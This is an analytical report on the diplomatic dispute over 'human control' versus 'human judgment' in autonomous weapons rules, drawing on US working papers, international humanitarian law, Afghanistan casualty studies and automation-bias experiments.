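# "Human control" or "human judgment" over weapons: the United States' objection to the term, and the replies

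## What is the dispute over "human control" about?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person activates it, can select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and they still disagree about how a common rule should describe the role that people keep. In a working paper submitted to those talks in August 2018, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States called "human control" "a term that risks obscuring the genuine challenges in human-machine interaction". Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, wants the term to be central to the law and asks for legal and other norms "that ensure meaningful human control over the use of force".

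Most states speak of human control. The United States instead says that force should carry out what commanders and operators intend, and that people should exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over it. The two sides agree on a good deal, including that people, never machines, are responsible for an attack. They disagree about whether a rule should require people to direct and limit the weapon, or require that the force be what people judged right and meant to use, however much of the work a machine does.

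### Autonomous weapons, drones and targeting software

Any attack involves working out what an object is, choosing it as the target and applying force to it, steps usually called identifying, selecting and engaging. A soldier with a rifle does all of this himself. An autonomous weapon carries out these steps on terms that people set beforehand. Its sensors collect data, its software compares the data with target characteristics that people have programmed, and it fires on a match. The operator may therefore not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish outlet Anews noted in a November 2026 explainer.

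One existing example is the Phalanx Close-In Weapon System, a radar-guided gun that warships carry against incoming missiles. According to the United States, it hits them with much greater speed and accuracy than a human gunner could. The crew decides when to switch it on, watches it work and can switch it off, but nobody presses a button for each missile. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with similar supervised defensive systems, some decades old.

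The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon as autonomous even if operators supervise it, as long as it needs no further input to select and engage targets. The directive has a separate entry for these "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, which let operators stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A weapon also does not need artificial intelligence to meet the definition; a fairly simple sensor and a list of target characteristics can be enough.

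The breadth of the Pentagon's definition explains some confusing news coverage. *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, a November 2026 article in IBTimes UK, cites experts who see no evidence yet that "fully autonomous lethal weapons" are in use. That can only be true of a narrower class of weapons than the Pentagon's, presumably those that search for and attack people or vehicles on their own.

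The pilot of a remotely piloted drone sits elsewhere, perhaps on another continent, but decides on every shot. In 2012 the British government said of its armed Reaper drones that "all weapons employment depends upon commands from the flight crew", a statement that Article 36, a British organisation concerned with weapons law, reproduced in *Killer Robots* (2013). The term "remotely operated" describes where the operator is, not how much of the targeting the aircraft's software does. Turning a piloted drone into an autonomous weapon may also require little technical change. The British Ministry of Defence wrote in 2011 that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". To prevent one way this could happen by accident, the first edition of the Pentagon's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required designers of semi-autonomous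 weapons for unmanned vehicles to ensure that a vehicle that lost communications would not select and attack targets that no authorised operator had chosen.

Other software finds targets and leaves the choice to a person. It may search radar or video data, mark the objects that look like targets, rank them, and show them to an operator who accepts or rejects each one. The US Department of Defense classes a weapon with such software as semi-autonomous if "operator control is retained over the decision to select individual targets". The Pentagon therefore uses the word "control" in its own definitions. The same class includes homing missiles such as the Javelin, which steers itself to a target that an operator has identified.

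The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if an operator selects its targets, and autonomous if the weapon selects them itself. The operator may select a group of targets, but it must be a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, and not a type of target, such as a model of tank. So an operator who picks out a formation and launches a missile at it is using a semi-autonomous weapon, while an operator who launches a missile to look for any tank of a certain model is using an autonomous one. This distinction does not settle how much the human selection is worth when software has already found the targets, and a large part of the dispute depends on that question.

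The term "control" also leaves open what is being controlled. A Phalanx crew does not control which missile the weapon fires at, or at what second. It has some control over the weapon's effects, because it decides when and where the gun is active and knows what kind of object will set it off. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out in 2014 that people were already using the phrase "meaningful human control" without saying whether they meant control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks. The ambiguity has lasted. Stop Killer Robots asked for control over "the use of force" in October 2025 and, five months later, for control "over weapons systems" in its *Statement on Box V* (2026). In its objection, the United States contrasted judgment over the use of force with "human control over the weapon", which is the narrower sense, so at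 least some of the dispute comes from people using "control" to mean two different things.

### The law on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons, as it does to rifles and bombs. Its main rules on attacks are distinction, proportionality and precautions.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. A gunner may shell an ammunition depot but not the school across the road. Proportionality forbids attacks, even on lawful targets, when the attacker expects civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Bombing a full apartment block to kill one sentry on its roof would break this rule. Precautions are the steps an attacker must take, where feasible, to spare civilians. If an air force can destroy a shell factory just as well at night, when the workers have gone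 home, it should not bomb the factory at noon.

Both sides accept these rules but disagree about how people can apply them through a machine. Distinction may sometimes require only recognising a signal, such as the emissions of an enemy radar. Proportionality is harder to reduce to data, because nobody can state in advance how much civilian harm would be excessive for a given military advantage. Article 36 concluded that proportionality requires a moral judgment by a human being. The United States also holds that the commander must make the legal judgments, and that no rule requires the machine to make them.

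But with an autonomous weapon, the commander may have to make those judgments earlier and with less knowledge of the exact target, and the facts can change in the meantime. The US paper itself gives the example of warring parties agreeing a ceasefire after a commander has authorised an attack but before the weapon strikes. According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, has warned that the rules are hard to follow with autonomous weapons because the weapons' effects are difficult to predict and limit.

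### The Convention and its consensus rule

States have argued about human control mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They adopted this treaty in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, and 128 countries are now parties. Its specific rules are in attached protocols, which cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, but no protocol covers autonomous weapons.

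The parties first held talks on the subject in May 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts has led the work since 2017. Despite its name, the Group is a negotiating body of government delegations. Campaign groups can address it but do not take part in its decisions. From 2024 the Group's Chair circulated successive drafts of elements for a possible agreement, which delegates call the "rolling text". The Group reports to the parties, who hold a Review Conference every five years (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The latest was in November 2026.

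Decisions under the Convention need consensus, so any one country can stop them. On the first day of the Review Conference, Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state backed the demand, but the session had to adjourn, according to IBTimes UK. The UN General Assembly in New York decides by majority. In December 2025 it adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to six, with seven abstentions, whereas a single objection could have stopped the text in Geneva. However, a General Assembly resolution of this kind is a recommendation and is not binding.

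Single words matter more in talks that require consensus than they would in a parliament. A government that cannot accept "control" can block any draft that contains the word, even if it has no allies and has not won the argument. Supporters of "control" can also block any draft that omits it. The drafters therefore need a phrase that both camps can sign, most likely one that each can read in its own way. The Associated Press made the general point, in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), that any deal under this rule will probably reflect the lowest common denominator.

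### Where the two terms come from

The American phrase is slightly older. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued on 21 November 2012, required that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 edition keeps those words.

"Meaningful human control" followed in April 2013, and Horowitz and Scharre credit Article 36 with the first use. The organisation was responding to the British government, which had told parliament a few weeks earlier that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the promise but thought it too weak. Someone always sets some limits on what a weapon does, so requiring only human control would exclude almost nothing. Article 36 therefore added the word "meaningful" and asked for such control "over individual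 attacks". In November 2013 it raised the issue in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), and by the first round of talks six months later the phrase had become a major theme. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign that promoted the phrase, formed in October 2012 and now has more than 300 member organisations, according to its *About Us* page.

The two phrases were therefore first used for different purposes. The Pentagon was telling its own designers and officials what to build into a weapon and what to check before fielding it, while Article 36 was proposing a rule of international law that would apply each time someone used a weapon. This may be part of why the two sides so often seem not to address each other's arguments.

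### Who stands where

The United States opposes a binding treaty and prefers non-binding guidelines, which would take five years to draft under its plan. Russia and Israel have also signalled that they will oppose binding rules, according to NPR reporting relayed by IBTimes UK. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the ICRC, the campaign groups and many states support binding rules. Before the Review Conference, seven of these states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations on rules against machines killing without human control or accountability.

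The number of treaty supporters depends on how support is measured. NPR counted at least 50 countries calling for a strict timetable for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 that spoke for a treaty during the conference. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee that called for negotiations on an instrument, a figure the ICRC cited in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

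These figures don't measure support for the word "control", because whether new rules should be binding is a separate question from whether they should refer to control or judgment. A state could in principle want a treaty that uses "judgment". The United States resists both binding rules and the word "control". On 21 November 2026 the parties settled neither question. They gave the Group of Experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and asked it to recommend in 2028 what legal form the text should take.

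## Why does the United States call "human control" a misleading term?

At the Group of Experts' first session, in November 2017, Lieutenant Colonel John Cherry, a US Marine Corps lawyer, assumed that states would not field weapons they could not control. He asked delegates to focus instead on "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as Evans reported in *Too Early for a Ban* (2018). The United States did not explain its objection to "control" until August 2018, when it submitted a working paper.

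In the paper, American officials gave four arguments against building the talks around control. First, governments understand the term differently. Second, people control different weapons in such different ways that a general discussion teaches little. Third, the law of armed conflict does not seek control for its own sake. Fourth, weapons with autonomous functions can give people more control over force. The fourth argument is somewhat at odds with the others because it treats greater control as a benefit.

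### A word with too many meanings

At the April 2018 session, delegations had talked about human control, supervision, oversight and judgment, and some had asked for standards that would guarantee a minimum level of control. The United States replied that "human control" was "subject to divergent interpretations that can hinder meaningful discussion". The worry is that governments could all sign a text requiring human control, each understand the term differently, and discover the disagreement only when one fielded a weapon that another thought illegal.

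The researchers Horowitz and Scharre had made the same complaint in 2015. They warned that without a clear definition "meaningful human control" could become an "empty platitude", which would seem to solve the problem of autonomy without doing so. Groups already differed over what the term required. Article 36 wanted operators to have "adequate" information about the target area. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of academics, wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" and a way to call off any attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre objected that commanders have lacked perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. A fighter pilot who relies wholly on sensors to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range could meet Article 36's requirement but would probably fail the Committee's.

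Bryant Walker Smith, an American law professor who has written extensively about automated driving, argued in *Controlling Humans and Machines* (Smith, 2016) that "control" already has too many meanings. An engineer may think of a loop of sensors and actuators, a lawyer of authority that one party grants another, and the public of runaway cars. Controlling something can mean commanding it or only keeping it in check. Even international courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over another body before that body's acts count as the state's own. Smith took no position on whether autonomous weapons should be lawful. He thought "control" could be defined, but that people would go on hearing its other meanings.

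The unclear meaning of "control" is a reason to prefer "judgment" only if "judgment" is clearer, and it does not seem to be. The United States calls "appropriate" a flexible term with no fixed level, and says that what is appropriate may differ between weapons, domains of warfare, operations and even functions of a single weapon. In Evans's summary of the 2017 statement, no one-size-fits-all level of human control suits every weapon system. The 2018 paper has almost the same sentence, with "judgment" in place of "control". Horowitz and Scharre noted that Article 36 told delegates in 2014 that "appropriate" human judgment was one of several phrases for the same or a similar concept. If the organisation that coined "meaningful human control" treats the American phrase as a near-synonym, the American phrase is unlikely to be much clearer.

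Using the two words together has done little to settle the disagreement either. Delegates spent part of the September 2025 session debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" means, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies whose staff attended the March 2026 session, still listed the role of human judgment and control among the issues that divided states most.

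A better defence of the American position is that a term can be flexible without being vague. "Judgment over the use of force" names what the judgment is about, and only the amount varies, whereas people who ask for control disagree about what they want to control. This is a fair point against the bare phrase "human control", but it is weaker once a text names the object, as Stop Killer Robots did when it asked for control over the use of force. The defence also leaves open who decides how much judgment is appropriate. Pentagon officials decide this when they review new kinds of autonomous weapon, but internationally each government would decide for itself.

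The law also contains many open terms. The rule on proportionality depends on what counts as "excessive" harm, and the rule on precautions on what is "feasible". Smith notes that in 1934 the US Congress deliberately left "control" undefined in its securities law, because it could not foresee all the ways one person might control a company, and left the courts to decide case by case. A weapons treaty would leave many of those decisions to the governments that own the weapons, so vagueness is a stronger objection in Geneva than in a US courtroom. But it is an objection to leaving "control" undefined, and it applies to "appropriate" as well.

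### Can one rule cover every weapon?

The second American argument is that how people control a weapon is often specific to that weapon, so what delegates learn about one may be of little use for the next. The United States added that the law of armed conflict has never contained broad standards for weapon control systems, and that technology changes so fast that new standards could be obsolete soon after states agreed on them.

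"Control" in this argument means the equipment used to operate a weapon, such as a stick, console or data link. The argument is correct in that sense, since a warship's gun console has little in common with an infantryman's missile launcher. But it is somewhat beside the point, because states that ask for human control are not asking for a treaty on equipment. The US armed forces also use the word more broadly, for work that commanders do whatever the weapon. In a 2018 report for CNA, a research organisation that analyses military operations under US government contracts, Larry Lewis quoted Air Force doctrine in which control consists of planning, direction, prioritization, synchronization, integration and deconfliction.

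The working paper also contains a counterexample. American officials recommended to other states the Pentagon's own rules for the interface between people and machines, which apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons generally. The interface must be "readily understandable" to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If the Pentagon can write a useful general rule about interfaces, states can presumably write one about control. But when technology changes, a treaty among 128 countries that decide by consensus would be much harder to revise than the Pentagon's directive.

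Road traffic law gives some idea of how a general rule holds up as technology changes. Smith describes treaties of 1949 and 1968 that, in nearly the same words, require drivers to be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals at all times. The rule covered both cars and ox carts. When manufacturers began to automate driving, some people in Europe worried that it would be an obstacle. States then amended one of the treaties to accept an automated system if the driver can override it or switch it off, or if it complies with international vehicle regulations. Although the United States could cite this as a case of technology making a standard outdated, the standard had lasted some six decades, and states amended it instead of abandoning it.

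By 2026 the United States had improved its argument. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published at the US Military Academy, American delegates now mainly oppose fixed thresholds, because the right amount of human involvement depends on the situation. A system that defends against drones in a high-threat area may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition (a weapon that circles while it looks for a target) over a city. Few people would dispute that, but the argument is weaker as an objection because the other side has already conceded the point. The Group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), asks for "context-appropriate" judgment and control, which also allows the amount to vary.

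The same delegates argue that fixed standards would handicap forces whose enemies accept no such limits. This is a serious strategic concern, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaint about vagueness, because a meaningless requirement would not handicap anyone.

### Control as a means

Third, the United States argued that existing treaties, such as the Convention and its protocols, "do not seek to enhance 'human control' as such", but seek distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions. In its view, control can help people comply with those rules, but it "is not, and should not be, an end in itself".

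This is a mostly accurate description of existing treaties. It is a weaker argument for leaving control out of a new rule, because the law already requires many things that are only means to an end. For example, it requires precautions in attack, which are valued only because they spare civilians.

The argument also does not apply to many supporters of human control. Horowitz and Scharre found two schools among them. One regards meaningful human control as a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can comply with existing law, and its members already agree that control is a means to an end. The other wants a new requirement, under which a weapon would be illegal without meaningful human control even if armies could use it within every existing rule. The American argument has force against this second school, whose members have to explain what would still be wrong with such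 a weapon. Horowitz and Scharre collected three answers. Two concern accountability and moral responsibility, which this report discusses later. The third is that a weapon can be lawful when it works and still be unsafe, because a single fault could lead it to attack many wrong targets before anyone intervened. The United States and its critics want much the same thing on this third point, since the United States also aims to prevent unintended engagements.

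One test of the claim about existing law is the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, which governments adopted at The Hague in 1907 and the United States ratified in 1909. A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, and nobody chooses the ship. The convention forbids unanchored mines unless they are built to disarm themselves within an hour after whoever laid them "ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed. The rule is looser for anchored mines that stay in place. If a navy stops watching them, it must warn shipowners of the danger zone as soon as military needs permit.

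So the loss of human control had legal consequences more than a century before the talks on autonomous weapons. But the treaty gives only limited support to those who favor the term "control". It allows the loss of control if the mine disarms itself within an hour. Its preamble gives the purpose as the security of peaceful shipping, so control is a means here as well. "Control" also cannot have meant choosing a target, since a contact mine strikes whatever runs into it. The drafters did not define the word, but they presumably meant something like staying close enough to watch the mine, recover it or warn others.

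The mines rule does show that states can write a specific means into a binding rule. Its drafters attached a duty to the moment when the person who laid the mine loses control of it, which is when the danger to bystanders begins. A similar rule for autonomous weapons might require them to shut down within a set time after operators lose contact. Directive 3000.09 comes close to this by requiring a weapon to stop or request further human input if it cannot finish an engagement in the time its commander intended.

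The 1907 treaty has a poor record as a working rule. It applied only when every country in a war was a party. The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that it has never strictly applied in any war, although it has influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow as binding. The treaty also leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship without touching it. This omission gives little support to the American claim that technology outruns standards, because only the word "contact" became outdated. A navy can lose control of an influence mine just as it can of a contact mine.

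Pakistan gave a more direct reply in March 2026, when some delegations again opposed human control because existing law does not mention it. According to Varella's (2026) paraphrase in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, Pakistan said states should ask whether the safeguards can meet the challenges of this century, not whether the words have appeared in the law before. Varella works for an organisation that wants a treaty, and this is a summary of the speech rather than its text, but the logic is sound. States negotiate new rules because the old ones may lack something, so a term's absence from existing law cannot settle whether new rules should include it. Supporters of Pakistan's reply still have to show that requiring control would protect people better than the existing rules do.

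### Does control protect civilians?

If control is a means, it matters how well it works. Lewis's report for CNA, published a few months before the American paper, is the most useful evidence on this because it draws on records of actual operations. He found that about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan came from misidentification, in which soldiers aimed at civilians they took for fighters.

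A case from Kunar province in May 2011 is typical. US soldiers at an observation post had been attacked daily for a week. On a nearby ridge they saw people who seemed to be digging, one with what looked like a weapon slung over the back, and their commander approved an attack in self-defence. The people were girls cutting grass with sickles. The attack killed one and wounded four, aged between 6 and 17. The soldiers had full control of their weapons, and a person decided to attack.

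Better planning helped protect civilians more than closer control at the moment of firing. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan weighed the risk to civilians when it planned operations. It watched areas beforehand to learn what normal life looked like, and it placed snipers in advance so that troops would need less artillery and fewer bombs. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions or to friendly troops. Lewis thought the changes worked largely because soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure.

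Lewis also compared armed drones with crewed aircraft. A drone pilot decides on every shot, with good cameras and precise weapons, yet drones in Afghanistan had ten times the rate of incidents with civilian casualties that crewed aircraft had. He blamed a complicated chain of command and poor sharing of information, and cautioned that the figure covered only one period and one theatre. It is still evidence against the view that direct human control of a weapon is enough to protect civilians.

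Lewis concluded that the Geneva talks should focus more on an outcome, preventing "inadvertent engagements", and less on matters of process such as human control. This is close to the US position, but he did not reject human control. He wanted states to treat it as a set of functions spread over the whole process of choosing and attacking targets, rather than as only pulling the trigger. A supporter of human control could accept nearly all his findings, since people direct and limit force by planning an operation and learning who lives in the area.

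Lewis's evidence is also about human error and includes no comparison with autonomous weapons, which he said states ought to make. And an army learns how many people a weapon has wrongly killed only after using it. Before then, officials have to decide whether to buy the weapon, and a commander whether to launch it, based on tests, training and limits on use. A rule about outcomes therefore also needs rules about process, whether or not states call them "control".

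### Weapons that find their own targets

Finally, the United States disputes the assumption that more autonomy means less human control. Sensors and computers let military personnel set when, where and how a weapon uses force without constantly steering it. The United States says smart weapons have "increased the degree of control that States exercise over the use of force".

The paper's examples differ in how much the person has chosen. The operator of a Javelin missile picks out a particular tank for it to hit. Users of the High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM), which homes in on radar signals, program in a category of target and decide when to fire and towards what area, and the missile locates the transmitter. The SMArt 155 is an artillery shell that searches for a target after gunners have fired it at a piece of ground. Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, wrote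 in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020) that such a munition may scan the ground with a short-wavelength radio sensor as it falls and detonate when it detects the shape of a tank's turret. The gunners choose the area and the type of target, but not the particular tank.

The United States does not think people delegated decisions to machines in any of these cases, because people chose the military effect and the weapon produced it. This argument is persuasive when these weapons are compared with older ones. An artillery battery firing ordinary shells would have to bombard the whole area to be sure of hitting the tanks, harming anyone else there.

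But this is control over the effects of force, and supporters of human control accept that sense of the word. In November 2017 the ICRC gave the Group a list of the elements of human control, which Lewis quotes. It included predictability, supervision with the ability to intervene, and limits on a weapon's tasks, types of target, surroundings, time of operation and movement. The American "when, where, and how" includes many of the same elements. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) proposed that a treaty should allow autonomous weapons to be used only against objects that are military objectives by nature, and should prohibit those that target people directly. Radars that guide air defences and tanks are presumably military by nature, so HARM and SMArt 155 might well satisfy the first limit. On this point the two sides disagree more about whether a treaty should set the limits or leave them to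 commanders than about what control is.

The examples also support a narrower conclusion than the one the United States draws. Each weapon looks for something distinctive, and the shell searches only briefly, so the examples don't support any conclusion about a machine that spends hours over a city looking for people. Ford did not claim otherwise. He found lethal autonomy defensible only in situations with few or no civilians, such as a tank battle in the desert, missile defence or combat between underwater vehicles.

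Smith compared two weapons to show that the line between a human attack narrowed by a machine and an attack by a machine is not obvious. When a pilot drops an advanced cluster munition on a wide area and its small bombs explode only near certain vehicles, this looks like a human attack that the weapon has narrowed. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into any enemy radar it detects, looks like a machine making the attack. Yet one could also call this a human attack on the whole area, which the drone narrows to radars. If pre-set limits are enough for control, a commander could authorise an ever larger area and claim to control everything that happens in it, while the sensor selects more and more of the targets. This is a problem for the American argument, and equally for supporters of control who would accept limits without saying how tight they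 must be.

Smith also worried that a law insisting on human control could make devices that restrain people look suspect, such as software that might stop a soldier from firing at a hospital. This worry supports the United States' objection, but his own analysis contains a remedy. A rule can make an informed human decision necessary for an attack without making it sufficient, so that either the person or the machine can stop the attack.

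Ford extended the American argument to include the judgment people exercise before a weapon is fired. He pointed out that a modern combat pilot sees the battle through software that sorts and ranks the output of many sensors, and could not check most of it. Some cockpit warnings would almost always lead the pilot to shoot. Ford thought people accept this because engineers used a great deal of judgment in designing the sensors and programming the software. He concluded that human judgment during a weapon's development and deployment may often matter more for compliance with the law than human control at any given moment.

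Ford may be right about the timing, but that is not a reason to prefer either word. If an engineer's work in the laboratory counts as judgment over the use of force, it can also count as control, because the engineer has decided what the weapon will respond to. Ford compared early judgment with late control, when a fair comparison would be between early and late judgment, or early and late control. His pilot is also uncomfortably similar to the operator who approves strikes by reflex, whom the United States describes as exercising little or no judgment.

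### The nuclear comparison

An American president has accepted the phrase for one kind of weapon. In November 2024 Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep "human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

This does not contradict the 2018 paper outright. The two leaders meant that a person must decide whether to use the weapon, which is very close to human judgment over the use of force. They cannot have meant control over the weapon itself, because nobody can steer or recall a ballistic missile once it is on its way. The American view that the right level of human involvement depends on context also allows a strict rule where a mistake could kill millions.

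The nuclear statement is harder to reconcile with the claim that the term itself misleads, because two rival governments used the term without defining it or waiting for a treaty to require it. The best American answer is that a political statement about one decision that very few people can make needs less precision than a binding rule for everything from ship guns to artillery shells. Even so, the phrase leaves some questions open, such as how far a president may rely on software that interprets signs of an incoming attack.

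Control of nuclear weapons, too, has always involved more than leaving people free to decide. Smith points out that launch codes exist to keep most people from using the weapons. An analyst he cites says the US Strategic Air Command generally resisted such technical safeguards in the early Cold War because it worried they would get in the way during a conflict.

The nuclear wording suggests a compromise for other weapons, requiring human control over decisions to use force. This partly answers the complaint about vagueness because it specifies what people must control, and it does not require anyone to steer the weapon. But a nuclear strike involves one decision that everybody can identify. When a gunner fires a shell that uses a sensor to find tanks, the gunner decides to fire and the sensor determines which tank the shell hits, if any. Governments that agreed on the compromise would still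 have to say whether a person must only decide to fire or must also choose the tank.

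## Can a person control a weapon without exercising judgment?

The United States thinks a person can control a weapon without exercising judgment, and much of its case for the word "judgment" depends on this. In their 2018 working paper, American officials imagined an operator who has meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon but is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" that the weapon recommends. They concluded that this operator exercises little or no judgment over the use of force. They also claimed that people can exercise judgment through automation, because a machine that does the basic tasks can leave the operator more time to understand the broader situation, and software that briefly takes control away from a person may carry out that person's intentions better.

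"Control" here means the power to aim, fire or stop a weapon. Judgment means working out whether it is right to use force against a particular target at a particular time, given the risk to civilians. Because control is a power and judgment is an activity, it is at least possible for a person to have one without the other.

### Four combinations

| | Much judgment | Little judgment |
|---|---|---|
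| **Much control** | Snipers whom NATO-led forces in Afghanistan positioned ahead of an operation | Operators of a medical machine who pressed a key to get past its error messages |
| **Little control** | A ship's crew that switches on a Phalanx gun against incoming missiles | A Patriot air-defence unit that fired automatically in 2003 at a missile that did not exist |

The snipers in Larry Lewis's study aimed and fired every shot themselves, after careful planning to spare civilians. A Phalanx crew fires none of the shots. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, notes that the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems can work the same way. The Phalanx crew exercises its judgment earlier, when it decides that the ship is under threat and that anything that sets off the gun in that stretch of sea will be a missile.

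The medical machine is a clear example of control without judgment, though it is not a weapon. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article in Military Times, says the machine often halted with a poorly explained error message, and operators had to "press P to proceed" with the treatment. Because the messages rarely indicated a real problem, operators learned to restart the machine dozens or hundreds of times a day. When it did malfunction, one operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave the patient repeated overdoses. The machine needed a person's approval to proceed, but that approval was worthless as a safeguard. The best-known reports of similar behaviour in military use concern Israeli operations in Gaza, and researchers dispute them.

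The table shows how much judgment people exercised, but not how good it was. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken identification instead. The crew had control and exercised judgment, but accepting the system's identification would have been better. Neither a standard that requires judgment nor one that requires control therefore ensures a good decision.

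### How often do people simply accept a machine's advice?

The operator in the American example is an extreme case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wrote that people can use automated output as a "heuristic replacement" for seeking out information themselves. Researchers came to distinguish errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice.

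Much of the early work used small American samples or concentrated on pilots. One of its findings, from a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite, is that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If an army improves its targeting software, operators may therefore check it less and be less ready for the rare mistake.

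Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, decided whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants practised five times with feedback, then did ten scored rounds, with seven or ten seconds to identify each partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, after giving an initial answer, they received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change that answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

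Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. People with the least background had a 20% chance of switching, those with somewhat more had a 25% chance, and those with the most had a 16% chance. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge producing overconfidence. But they counted every change of answer, including changes that followed correct advice, so the rates measure willingness to rely on AI and are only indirect evidence of relying on it too much.

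The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues is more useful on this point because it separated good advice from bad. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The trials counted include those in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it and the public had an 18.2% chance.

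Both groups seemed much more prone to the opposite error, rejecting correct AI advice. Cadets did so in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures may be too high. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the 516 cadet trials are almost exactly the number expected if they had included every easier round with AI advice. If so, some people counted as rejecting correct advice may have agreed with it from the start and had nothing to change. The same problem would make the rates of automation bias look too low.

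The cadets also answered 77% of the practice questions correctly, against 52% for the public, and knew more about AI. The researchers adjusted for both and still found a difference, which they think probably reflects military training, though they say they cannot prove this. The result gives the United States some support, because it suggests that officers will not necessarily approve whatever a machine recommends. But the participants gave an answer before they saw the advice. An operator who receives a list of targets has no earlier answer to defend, and might accept more of them. The participants also told aircraft apart by wing shape, which is only the first part of deciding whether to use force.

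Other studies point in different directions. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation, then gave them a robot's opinion. Participants reversed their identifications even though the robot disagreed at random. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers on ethical decisions in the military, no participant described following the machine blindly, and some wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. People may not notice how much they rely on a machine, so their reports are weaker evidence than their behavior. Moral advice may also make people more wary than a label on a radar screen does.

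### Approval times in Gaza

Israel's armed forces have used two AI systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early reports on Lavender claimed that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike it proposed. If that is accurate, the case is very close to the American example, because the operator could stop every strike but had almost no chance of deciding well.

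Kahn and colleagues consider those reports "likely incorrect". Citing Elizabeth Dwoskin's December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they suggest that the way Israel used Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target its commanders required under their rules of engagement. They make this point cautiously, in a footnote that sets the wider controversy aside. The footnote is reason to treat the approval times as contested, but not enough to reject them.

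The two accounts imply different remedies. If operators approved strikes within seconds, a longer review by better-trained people might have helped. If commanders had decided to accept weak identifications, a careful operator who applied their rules would have approved many of the same strikes. On the second account, commanders did exercise judgment, but over a policy for many strikes rather than over each one. The Pentagon's standard refers to the judgment of "commanders and operators", which leaves open how far a commander's judgment can replace an operator's.

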